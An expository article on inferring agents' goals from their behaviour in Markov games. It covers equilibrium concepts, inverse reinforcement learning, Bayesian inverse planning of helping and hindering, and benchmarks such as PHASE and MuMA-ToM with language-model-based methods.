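# Inferring agents' goals from their behaviour in Markov games

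## What does it mean to infer a goal in a Markov game?

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several agents who act at the same time in a shared, changing environment, each with its own reward. Game theorists also call it a stochastic game. Researchers mostly use such models to compute how each agent should act, given what it wants. Goal inference is the reverse problem, in which an observer sees what the agents do and tries to work out what each one wants.

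The main reason to infer rewards rather than copy behaviour is that copied behaviour may be of little use once the surroundings change, whereas someone who has recovered the reward behind the behaviour can make a new plan. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the advantages of inferring rewards, along with debugging imitation programs and understanding agents' intentions. Economists also use inferred rewards for tasks such as designing contracts and predicting what people would do under different rules.

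If a single agent goes left, it presumably wanted something on the left. With two agents, one may go left only because the other is about to go right. We need to define the game to say precisely what an observer can conclude.

### The game

A Markov game has $N$ agents and a set $S$ of states, where a state contains everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next. In each state $s$ every agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from its own set $A_i$. The agents pick simultaneously, and their picks together form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$. Finally, each agent has a reward function $r_i(s, a)$, a number that depends on the state and on what *everybody* does. Agent $i$ tries to maximise its expected total reward over time,

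$$u_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, r_i(s^t, a^t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agents' rewards may coincide, as in a team, or sum to zero, as in chess, or stand in any relation between these.

The running example is a doorway wide enough for one person. A and B stand on opposite sides, and each wants to get to the other side. B is carrying a box and needs two clear steps to get through, while A needs one. On every step, each can go or wait. If both go, they jam and neither moves. Each receives a reward of 10 on arriving, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The state records who has crossed and how many steps B still needs.

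Shapley (1953) introduced Markov games, also called stochastic games, in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe them as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that two players with exactly opposed rewards always have a stable pair of stationary policies, meaning policies that depend on the current state and not on the time step. Fink later extended the result to many players with arbitrary rewards, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought the model to researchers who build learning agents. Their standard tool was the Markov decision process (MDP), which is a Markov game with one agent. Littman presented Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs but later learned that Markov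 games came first. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman points out that convergence results for stochastic games date from 1953 and MDPs only from 1957.

Three more terms complete the forward picture. A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes each action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and joint actions, $(s^0, a^0, s^1, a^1, \dots)$. And the action value is the total discounted reward that agent $i$ can expect if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow their policies $\pi$:

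$$Q_i^{\pi}(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_i^{\pi}(s'),$$

where $V_i^{\pi}(s')$ is what agent $i$ can expect from state $s'$ onwards. Agent $i$ controls only its own part of $a$. What it needs for its decision is the average over what the others may do, which we can write

$$\bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, Q_i^{\pi}(s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

with $-i$ standing for all agents except $i$.

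Suppose that B's policy at the doorway is to keep walking. If A waits twice and then goes, A collects 10 two steps late, which is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. If A pushes forward first, the jam delays A by one more step and the value drops to 7.29. If B's policy is instead to hold back until A is through, going at once is worth 10 to A, and waiting a step is worth 9. A's better action therefore depends on B's policy, even though A's reward function is the same in both cases.

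### Best responses, equilibria and mistakes

A policy that does as well as possible against the others' fixed policies is a best response. Waiting is A's best response to a B who walks on, and going is A's best response to a B who holds back. If every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Formally, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

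$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}).$$

The doorway example has at least two Nash equilibria, one in which B goes first and one in which A does. In either one, neither person can gain by changing only their own strategy. So even an observer who knew both reward functions could not deduce from them who goes first.

Some equilibria require randomness. In rock, paper, scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who has noticed it. The same is true in the small soccer game on which Littman tested his algorithm, where two players move on a four-by-five grid and one of them holds the ball. A defender can block a predictable attacker forever, so the attacker has to choose at random, in one position between stepping south and standing still. Littman trained some players with single-agent Q-learning, which looks for predictable policies, and others with a variant that plans for the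 worst-case opponent. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning players won no games against their challengers, while the worst-case planners won 35.0% and 37.5%, short of the half that perfect play would secure. An observer who sees an attacker sometimes stand still therefore can't conclude from this alone that it isn't trying to score.

Nash equilibrium is still awkward for inference because it doesn't allow for mistakes. An agent in Nash equilibrium never takes an action that is worse than another available to it. Suppose that A, who wants to cross, absent-mindedly bumps into B once. Under a strict Nash assumption, that one bump permanently rules out A's true goal, however sensibly A behaves afterwards.

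McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, supplied the usual remedy. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), agents choose better actions more often, but not always, and each takes into account that the others err in the same way. The common version uses the softmax formula, also known as the logit:

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\lambda\, \bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s, a_i)\right)}{\sum_{a_i'} \exp\left(\lambda\, \bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s, a_i')\right)}.$$

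The number $\lambda$ measures how sharply the agent tells good actions from bad ones, and its inverse, $1/\lambda$, is the temperature. At $\lambda = 0$ (infinite temperature) the agent picks at random. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches a best response. Take A's first decision at the doorway, with B walking on: waiting is worth 8.1 and pushing 7.29. With $\lambda = 2$, A waits with probability 0.83; with $\lambda = 5$, with probability 0.98. Costly errors are rarer than cheap ones, which seems about right as a description of people. (These figures hold B to its course and let A plan as if it will make no slips later. A full QRE solves for everyone's slips at once, because the policies on the left of the formula also determine the action values on the right.)

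McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists in one-shot games and that, as the errors vanish, the softmax version approaches a subset of the Nash equilibria. Their follow-up, *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), extended the idea to games with several moves. QRE is still used for inference. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) treats observed play in zero-sum Markov games as a QRE to recover the rewards.

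*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that without further assumptions about the errors, QRE can rationalise any distribution of behaviour in any one-shot game. An observer who relaxes Nash to QRE without such assumptions therefore learns nothing about the agents' goals. The softmax form supplies these assumptions, so whoever adopts it is making a claim about how the agents make mistakes.

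### Running the model backwards

The observer knows the states, the actions, the transition function and the discount factor, but not the reward functions. From a record of behaviour, the observer seeks reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_N$ under which that behaviour would be an equilibrium, whether Nash or QRE. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines an inverse game as a game with the payoffs omitted, plus an observed set of strategies. Usually many reward functions fit. Under Nash, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no agent can gain by deviating. Under the softmax formula, zero rewards would make every action equally likely, so they fit only agents who pick uniformly at random. The observer may also seek less than a whole reward function, such as the place that an agent is trying to reach.

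Studies differ in how much of the remaining model they assume the observer knows. Yu and colleagues built their method for games in which the observer is not given the transition function. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) drops the assumption that the observer knows the agents' temperature, and recovers it together with the rewards. Because doubling every reward while halving $\lambda$ leaves every probability in the softmax formula unchanged, the paper fixes the overall scale of the agents' action values in advance.

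Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science arrived at the inverse problem separately, both starting with a single agent. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed it as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They suggested using IRL to learn a skill from someone who has it, or to find out what reward a natural system is maximising. The cognitive scientists wanted to explain how people understand one another. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed that people have a model of how a rational agent would pursue a goal, and invert it when they see an action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) stated the idea more fully in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, where the agent plans only approximately rationally,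 given its beliefs about the world.

That clause about beliefs matters less in a Markov game than in life, because the definition above lets every agent see the true state. Beliefs about the other agents' policies still matter, and assuming equilibrium means assuming that those beliefs are correct.

Researchers extended this work to several agents within a decade. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, applied inverse planning to agents whose goals concern one another. In 2010, Natarajan and colleagues extended IRL to several cooperating agents. In 2015, Kuleshov and Schrijvers studied how to compute payoffs that rationalise an observed equilibrium. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) credits them with introducing inverse game theory for games with a compact description.

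### Knowing the policies, or only having watched

"Observed behaviour" can mean either the agents' full policies or a sample of their play. Theorists often assume that the observer knows each agent's policy exactly, meaning the probability of every action in every state, including states the agents rarely or never reach. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, defines the problem as a Markov game without its reward plus the joint policy of a group of experts. A real observer usually has only a finite number of trajectories. The distinction goes back to the start of IRL. Two of the three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* need the entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which Ng and Russell call the more realistic case.

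An exact policy is very informative if the agents follow the softmax formula. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{\pi_i(a_i \mid s)}{\pi_i(a_i' \mid s)} = \lambda \left( \bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s, a_i) - \bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s, a_i') \right).$$

So an observer who knows that A waits with probability 0.835 and that $\lambda = 2$ can calculate that waiting is worth 0.81 more to A than pushing. The observer then knows the action-value differences exactly, but still has to infer the rewards from them.

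Suppose instead that an observer has seen A in that state ten times and counted seven waits. The usual 95% confidence interval for the probability of waiting is about 0.35 to 0.93. At the lower end, A prefers pushing to waiting, so the observer cannot yet tell which action A prefers, let alone by how much.

Small samples cause a different problem under a Nash assumption. An action that an agent plays with any positive probability must be a best response, while an action that it never plays may be much worse. The inference therefore depends on whether an agent plays an action rarely or never, which is hard to tell from a small sample. Ten observations without a push are compatible, at the same 95% level, with a probability of pushing as high as about 0.3. The trajectories also don't show what agents would do in states they never reached. A policy would specify what A does when B drops the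 box and blocks the way, but if B never does this while being observed, the trajectories don't show A's response.

Goktas and colleagues define different problems depending on what the observer sees. If the observer knows the equilibrium strategies, the problem is to find payoffs that make them an equilibrium. If the observer has only sampled histories, the problem is to find both payoffs and an equilibrium that would reproduce those histories on average. In a third case, the observer sees only something computed from the histories, such as the agents' aggregate behaviour.

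### Why the other agents are not scenery

Studying the agents one at a time leads to an error that we can calculate in the doorway example. This simpler approach applies single-agent IRL or inverse planning to A's trajectory and treats everything else as background.

The observer sees A wait, wait again while B comes through with the box, and then walk through. The two candidate goals for A are to reach the far side, with the reward of 10 as before, and to be at the doorway, with a reward of 1 for every step that ends there. Let $\lambda = 2$, and assume the observer initially considers the two goals equally likely.

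An observer who leaves B out of the model sees an open door. If A wanted to reach the far side, going at once would be worth 10 and waiting one step would be worth 9, so A would wait at each step with probability 0.12. If A wanted to be at the doorway, staying would be worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ and leaving for one step would be worth 9, so A would wait at each step with probability 0.88. After the two waits, the observer's odds are 55 to 1 that A wants to be at the doorway.

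Once the model includes B, a person heading for the far side would wait, since pushing only causes a jam. The doorway hypothesis also fits A's behaviour less well than before. If A merely liked standing in the doorway, A would lose nothing by bumping into B, because the jam would leave A there anyway. Under that goal, waiting and pushing therefore each have a probability of one half.

| What A does | B left out: A wants far side | B left out: A wants doorway | B included: A wants far side | B included: A wants doorway |
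|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits (B needs two steps) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Waits (B needs one step) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Goes (door clear) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Whole trajectory | 0.013 | 0.092 | 0.63 | 0.030 |

Over the whole trajectory, the observer who includes B favours the far side by 21 to 1, while the one who leaves B out still favours the doorway by about 7 to 1, even after watching A walk away from it.

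The single-agent approach gives the right result for this trajectory if B is included in the state as a moving obstacle, as any sensible modeller would do. The columns that include B are calculated on the assumption that B keeps walking whatever A does. Littman objected that MDPs can include other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, but B's behaviour happened to be fixed here.

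But B is choosing too. B walks on because A gives way, and in the doorway's other equilibrium B waits and A goes first. If an observer treats B's walking on as part of the environment's dynamics and the pair then switch equilibria, the observer will find that the dynamics have changed, although neither agent's goal has. The observer also learns nothing about what B wants, having modelled B as an obstacle with no goals.

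Treating B as a moving obstacle also leaves no room for goals that are about B. In the calculation above, A waits only to avoid the jam. A might instead be waiting because it wants B to get through, or standing there to stop B. In Littman's soccer game, a player who tries to step onto an occupied square loses the ball to whoever is standing on it, so a good defensive move is to stand where the other player wants to go. Ullman and colleagues set out to infer the goals of helping and hindering, which an observer cannot write down without a model in which B has goals too.

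## How does an observer decide which candidate goals best explain what the agents did?

At the doorway, the observer compared two candidate goals for A by calculating how probable each made A's actions. That was easy because B's behaviour was given. Usually the observer knows neither agent's goal, so the correct interpretation of one agent's action depends on what the other agent wants.

Bayesian inverse planning treats each complete assignment of goals, one to each agent, as a single hypothesis. The observer starts with a prior probability for every hypothesis and uses a planner (a program that computes how agents with given goals would act) to calculate how likely the observed actions are under each. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability the observer should assign to each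 hypothesis after watching the agents.

### A box and two unknown goals

Suppose B wants to reach either the left or the right end of a corridor and needs a box when it arrives. A wants either to help or to hinder B. A knows which end B wants to reach, but the observer doesn't. The observer considers four joint hypotheses and gives each a prior of one quarter.

A moves first and pushes the box left. A helper would do this if B wanted left, and a hinderer would do it if B wanted right. Because agents make mistakes, we assume the push has probability 0.8 under those two hypotheses and 0.2 under the others. Then B walks left, which has probability 0.9 if B wants left and 0.1 if B wants right.

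| Joint hypothesis | Prior | After A's push | After B's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wants left, A helps | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| B wants left, A hinders | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| B wants right, A helps | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| B wants right, A hinders | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| **Total for "A helps"** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| **Total for "B wants left"** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The bottom two rows are marginals, which give the probability of one agent's goal summed over all the goals the other agent might have. The push changes the joint posterior considerably but leaves both marginals at exactly one half. The observer now has odds of 4 to 1 that A is a helper if B wants left, and the same odds that A is a hinderer if B wants right. B's step then largely reveals where B is going, which raises the probability that A is helping to 0.74, even though A has done nothing since the push.

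An observer who wrote down only the two marginals after the push, and threw the joint table away, would still have A at one half after B's step. The evidence about A was in the connection between the two goals. This is why the observer has to infer the goals jointly. More pushing would not have helped by itself, either: A could push ten boxes left and both marginals would stay at one half until B moved. (With two pushes instead of one, B's step takes the probability of helping to 0.85.)

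The observer can also learn about B's goal from A's behaviour. If the observer had started out 70% confident that A is a helper, the push alone would have raised the probability that B wants left from 0.5 to 0.62 before B had moved.

In general, write a joint hypothesis as $H = (g_1, \dots, g_N)$, where $g_i$ is agent $i$'s goal, and let $\tau$ be the observed trajectory. Then

$$P(H \mid \tau) \propto P(H) \prod_t \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i^H(a_i^t \mid s^t),$$

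where $\pi_i^H$ is the policy that the planner computes for agent $i$ on the assumption that $H$ is true. The transition probabilities drop out because they are the same under every hypothesis. The marginal for one agent is the sum over all the others' goals:

$$P(g_i \mid \tau) = \sum_{g_{-i}} P(g_i, g_{-i} \mid \tau).$$

An observer can study agents one at a time if each agent's policy depends only on its own goal and the goals are independent under the prior. The product in the formula then splits into a separate factor for each agent, so the observer loses no information by studying them separately. This might be true of two strangers crossing a large empty square. The product doesn't split this way if one agent adapts to what another wants, as A does here.

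Most work in this tradition uses the softmax formula for the policy. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which combines language models with inverse planning, defends softmax as a common choice that can account for non-systematic departures from the best action. Softmax does not account for systematic departures, so someone who always takes the long way round out of habit will look like someone who wants something on that route.

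A more basic limitation is that the posterior ranks only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose A might also want the box on the left, or on the right, for reasons unrelated to B. If A's four possible motives have equal priors and A pushes towards its preferred side with probability 0.8, then after the same two actions the probability that A is helping is 0.37, and the probability that A just wants the box on the left is 0.40. The earlier figure of 0.74 depended on the observer having ruled out self-interest before watching.

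### Helping and hindering

The values 0.8 and 0.2 were stipulations. To calculate them, an observer needs a planner for an agent whose goal is about another agent, and Ullman and colleagues built one. Their idea was to make the other agent's reward part of one's own. If B has an ordinary goal with reward $r_B$, then A's reward is

$$r_A(s, a_A) = \rho \, \mathbb{E}\left[r_B(s, a_B)\right] - c(s, a_A),$$

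where $c$ is the cost of A's own action and the expectation runs over what A predicts B will do. The number $\rho$ is the social weight. A positive value makes A a helper and a negative value makes it a hinderer, and its size determines how much trouble A will go to.

This definition doesn't specify any particular movement, so pushing B towards its goal, clearing an obstacle and stepping out of the way can all count as helping, depending on the layout and the agents' positions. The planner computes which of them a helper would choose.

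A needs to predict what B will do, though, and B's best plan may depend on its prediction of A, and so on without end. Ullman and colleagues stop this regress by assuming that B plans as if A moved at random, with a preference for moves with small penalties. A then expects B to follow the resulting policy and plans accordingly.

Besides saving computation, the cut-off gives one prediction per hypothesis, because the model plans for B first and A second. In the doorway example, the same pair of goals had two equilibria, so the goals alone did not determine how probable each action was. However, the modelled B never anticipates being hindered. If a real B takes a detour to avoid being blocked, the model cannot explain the detour well and may attribute some other goal to B.

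Ullman and colleagues compared the model with people. They made 24 short animations in which a Large agent and a Small agent move around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The Small agent wants one of the two, and its moves fail about 40% of the time. The Large agent can push the Small one and, in half of the animations, a boulder. Twenty adults watched each animation cut off at four different points and chose whether the Large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping or was hindering. As a rival, the researchers fitted a regression on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and whether it was shrinking, to the viewers' own average judgments. The correlations with those judgments were:

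| | Flower | Tree | Helping | Hindering | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Visual cues | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The cue model did slightly better on the flower and tree goals, as expected, since moving towards a tree is most of the visible evidence of wanting to reach it. But it was poor at telling helping from hindering, and gave roughly even odds in many clips where viewers were nearly certain which they were seeing. It also transferred badly. When the researchers fitted it to the animations without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation with viewers' judgements fell to 0.42. In the other direction, it fell to 0.36.

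The inverse-planning model also had some flexibility, because Ullman and colleagues averaged over ranges of reward parameters that they had picked to fit these animations well. But the model with ten freely weighted cues was much more flexible and still did worse.

The model and viewers sometimes disagreed. In one scenario, the Small agent is about to reach the flower when the Large agent comes up from behind, pushes it one step closer and goes off to the tree. Viewers took the push as strong evidence of helping. Under the model, it was not strong evidence, because the Small agent was nearly there anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. The model also can't account for people who help when the other agent can't succeed, as they often do, because its helpers are rewarded only for the other agent's success.

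Researchers who study infants have long asked whether such judgments need a theory of minds. In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) used experiments with 10-month-olds and a Bayesian model to argue that preverbal infants, too, judge helpful and unhelpful acts by the mental states behind them.

However, an observer cannot always identify a helper from its behaviour. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the help-or-hinder model with a strong robot and a weak, animate piece of cheese in a kitchen with a pink and a green tile. Their observer weighs 30 joint hypotheses: two possible goals for the cheese, three for the robot (either tile or neither) and five social weights from −3 to +3. In one run, they gave the robot a helpful social weight and let both characters act optimally. The cheese reached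 the pink tile and the robot went to the green one. The observer correctly inferred both goals but remained uncertain about the social weight, because a helpful robot behaves just like an indifferent one when there is nothing to help with.

Chandra and colleagues then searched for animations that would make the observer most confident that the robot was helping. They found one in which the robot pushes the cheese onto its tile and steps back. In one of their studies, viewers of animations made this way were nine times more likely to identify the relationship correctly than viewers of ordinary optimal behaviour. The search was possible because the animators could choose the situation and the movements, which an observer of real agents can't do.

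### PHASE: scoring the inferences against the truth

The correlations in the help-or-hinder study measure agreement with viewers, who can be wrong. To check whether an inference is correct, researchers need behaviour whose goals they know. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues produced such a dataset by simulation in *PHASE* (2021). Ying, Huang and colleagues have since used it to compare people with several kinds of program in detail, in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026).

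PHASE contains 500 animations, each showing two agents in a walled area with coloured landmarks in its four corners and movable circles. The agents are physical bodies with different sizes and strengths. They collide, grab circles, get stuck in gaps and sometimes fail to move things that are too heavy for them. Each agent has one of 36 goals, such as getting the blue circle to the red landmark, keeping it away from there, or reaching the other agent. The simulated agents act on the reward

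$$R_i = (1 - |\alpha_{ij}|)\, R(s, g_i) + \alpha_{ij}\, R(s, g_j) + C(a),$$

in which the social weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is −1, 0 or 1 and $C(a)$ is a (negative) term for effort. Like Ullman's Large agent, an agent here is either wholly social or wholly self-interested. PHASE is also not quite a Markov game, since the agents have a limited field of view and have to look for things. They do know each other's goals.

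Ying and colleagues sort the animations into four types. In collaborative animations the agents share a goal, and in independent ones their goals don't conflict. In competing ones the agents want the same object in different places. In opposing ones one agent's goal is to stop the other from reaching its own. These types give the three possible relations between agents: friendly, neutral and adversarial.

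The inverse-planning program in the study is SIMPLE (for "simulation, planning and local estimation"). Each of its hypotheses includes both agents' goals, both social weights and both physical strengths. Strength has to be in there because an agent that fails to move a circle may be too weak to move it or may not be trying. SIMPLE then works as follows:

1. It proposes 15 joint hypotheses from the raw motion. An agent that ended up near something, or got closer to it, probably wanted it.
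2. For each hypothesis, it runs a planner for both agents inside a physics engine and gets a simulated trajectory $\hat{s}$.
3. It compares the simulated positions with the observed ones. The likelihood is $e^{-\beta \sum_t \lVert s^t - \hat{s}^t \rVert}$, so it shrinks as the two trajectories drift apart.
4. It picks a short stretch of the animation, preferring those where simulation and observation disagree most, and proposes a revised hypothesis from that stretch alone. A standard sampling rule (Metropolis–Hastings) decides whether to keep the revision.
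5. After six rounds, it adds up the surviving hypotheses to get the marginal probability of each goal and relation.

Step 3 replaces the action-by-action likelihood used so far, so the researchers don't have to recover the agents' forces from the video. But an agent that pursues the simulated goal by another route can score badly.

In one experiment, 200 people judged 100 test animations, with 20 people per animation. They picked the correct goal 78% of the time, where guessing at random among 36 goals would get about 3%, and the correct relation 89% of the time. They also agreed closely with one another. Answers from random halves of the group correlated at 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relations. The animations are presumably not too artificial, because in a separate test where people controlled the agents by keyboard, the most common answer among viewers was right for 96.5% of the goals,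 against 97% for matching animations from the simulator.

SIMPLE was the most accurate of the programs on both goals and relations. In three of the four scenario types its accuracy on goals did not differ significantly from that of people, and on relations it did not differ in any. Its probabilities also tracked how divided people were, correlating with the distribution of their answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations. All of the alternatives stayed below 0.6. They were:

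- SocialGNN, a graph neural network that learns to label animations from examples and does no planning. Its inputs are the agents, objects and landmarks, and which of them are touching or close.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model that Google released in 2025. The researchers gave it the video and the full list of goals and asked for probabilities.
- A version of inverse planning without physics, which works only from coarse facts such as "the agent is touching the circle".

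The version without physics is the most useful comparison because it isolates the contribution of physics. In independent scenarios, it was good at recognising that the relation was neutral but got only 35% of the goals right, so an observer can tell that two agents are pursuing separate goals without knowing what those goals are.

The comparison with SocialGNN is harder to assess. Ying and colleagues describe a split into 320 training, 80 validation and 100 test animations, but elsewhere say that they trained SocialGNN on all 500. If the training set included the test animations, SocialGNN had an unfair advantage and still performed worse. Gemini's failure is a result about one model from 2025, and newer models may do better.

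### Why competing scenarios were hard

SIMPLE was least accurate at inferring goals in competing scenarios, where it got 59% right and people got 76%. There were few such cases, and the 95% confidence interval for SIMPLE runs from 41% to 77%, so the true gap could be large or close to zero.

Ying and colleagues identify the tug-of-war as the cause. Two agents grab the same circle and pull in different directions. An observer sees a cluster of shapes lurching about, and its motion depends on the sum of the two forces, not on either agent's intention. If red is pulling the circle towards yellow, green's pull towards the blue landmark looks much like a pull away from yellow. While both hold on, "green wants the circle at blue" and "green wants to thwart red" have about the same likelihood. In one animation, where green eventually steals the circle, SIMPLE inferred red's goal correctly but put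 much of its probability for green on keeping the circle away from red's landmark.

In the box example, A's push to the left had two good explanations, and only B's separate movement distinguished them. A physical tug-of-war has the same ambiguity, but neither agent moves separately. Ying and colleagues note that the agents' movements before contact often reveal the goal, and that a frame-by-frame likelihood may give those movements too little weight.

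SocialGNN made a different mistake on the same animations. Two agents competing for an object can move together with it as if they were carrying it, and SocialGNN often mistook competing goals for collaborative ones. In competing scenarios, its accuracy on the agents' relations was zero, while SIMPLE's was 91%. Cooperating agents would move the object smoothly, so the trajectory SIMPLE simulates for cooperation doesn't match the jerky one it observes. SIMPLE therefore usually recognised that the agents were competing, and its errors were about what they were competing for.

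These relations last only as long as an animation. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the approach to lasting relationships between people. It models actions as things a pair does jointly and treats the relationship as one of the unknowns.

### Language models in place of planners

SIMPLE needs a physics engine and a planner written for its small world. Nobody has such a planner for an ordinary kitchen where people also talk. Since 2024, several groups have therefore used language models to estimate the likelihood of an action given a person's goals and beliefs.

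*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied this to interactions between two people. The benchmark has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 simulated household scenes, shown partly in video and partly in text. In a typical scene, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica directs him to a cabinet that does not contain it. The task is to decide whether Jessica was helping, hindering or indifferent, assuming she knew what was in the cabinet.

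Their method, LIMP, first has language models turn video and text into a list of actions and utterances. For each answer option, it writes a hypothesis about what the person believes about the scene, whether they mean to help or hinder, and what they believe the other person wants. GPT-4o then estimates the probability of each action and utterance under each hypothesis, given everything that has happened so far. LIMP multiplies these probabilities together, as in the formula for the joint posterior, treating speech as a kind of action.

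LIMP answered 76.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o when asked the questions directly and 93.5% for people. On the questions about helping and hindering, LIMP got 67.7% and GPT-4o got 39.6%, which is not much better than guessing among three options. Better perception doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4o still reached only 53.2% when given a correct list of the actions. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that language models are better at predicting actions from goals than at inferring goals from actions. For example, a model can produce a suitable lie when told that someone wants to mislead a friend, but it has more difficulty recognising that a statement was a lie. Inverse planning uses the model only to estimate how likely the actions are under each candidate goal, then applies Bayes' rule to infer the goal.

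An earlier method of the same type, which considered only the goals and beliefs of single agents, scored 33.9%, or about chance. Its low score seems to support joint inference, but the missing social goals may not fully explain it, because the earlier method also relied on hand-designed symbols and on training from another dataset.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the process. LIMP uses three mental variables that people chose in advance. AutoToM has a language model propose the variables and a few possible values for each, then estimate every conditional probability the calculation needs. It starts with the latest time step and as few variables as possible. If the resulting posterior is too spread out, it adds a variable or goes back one more time step. On MuMA-ToM it scored 81.4%, compared with 63.6% for GPT-4o working from the same extracted text and 84.0%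 for a version whose variables Zhang and colleagues specified by hand.

This design stops when the posterior is concentrated, but a concentrated posterior can be wrong. In the box example, leaving out the possibility that A wanted the box for itself made the answer more confident and less trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues also report that the language model's likelihood estimates become inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, as they are in the tug-of-war.

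Larger language models give somewhat better likelihoods. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, using a benchmark in which one person searches for things at home. Without special training, accuracy was 65.2% with a model of 8 billion parameters and 69.4% with one of 405 billion. Specialised training made a larger difference. Accuracy rose to 81.3% when they adjusted the large model's probabilities using those of a small model trained on simulated household activities.

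In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, and the robot has to infer what the person's target looks like. A language model predicts what the person would do under each candidate target, and a second call to the model rates how well the predictions match what the person did. This rating serves as an approximate likelihood. *UserHarness* (2026) uses the household scenes of MuMA-ToM and tracks what each person has heard. It treats a statement both as an observation, which changes the listener's beliefs only if they hear it, and as an action, which gives evidence about whether the speaker means to help.

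### The cost of more hypotheses

The number of joint hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 36 possible goals each, two agents have 1,296 combinations, three have 46,656 and four have about 1.7 million. Including hypotheses about social weights, strengths and team membership multiplies these figures. The observer may also have to run the planner separately for each combination, because changing B's goal changes what a helpful A would do.

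Goals are harder to infer when agents may hold false beliefs. If Jessica might be wrong about the cabinet, a bad tip could be a lie or an honest mistake. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) therefore computes a posterior over goals and beliefs together, which requires summing over possible states of the world. The possibility of false beliefs also makes actions weaker evidence of goals. In the box example, if A has a one-in-four chance of being mistaken about which end B wants, the probability that A is helping, after the same push and the same step, is 0.62 instead of 0.74. If A is only guessing what B wants, its push is no evidence about its intentions.

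Shi and colleagues found that many combinations of belief, social goal and belief about the other agent's goal could explain the same scene equally well. MuMA-ToM avoids this problem by fixing or pairing some of these variables in each question, which leaves one clear answer. LIMP's 76.6% is therefore a score for choosing among three prepared explanations. An observer who had to find the explanation without such help would probably do worse.

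An observer can score every hypothesis when the list is short, as NIPE does, but longer lists require ways to reduce the computation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reduces the planning needed for a single agent. It models the agent as planning a few steps at a time and then replanning, so the program can extend its earlier plans as new actions come in instead of starting again. The same assumption lets the program account for agents who fail and backtrack. Researchers can also do the expensive computation in advance, by training a network to imitate the posterior, as Ying and colleagues propose for SIMPLE, or by training one policy that takes the goal as an input and using it to compute the likelihoods.

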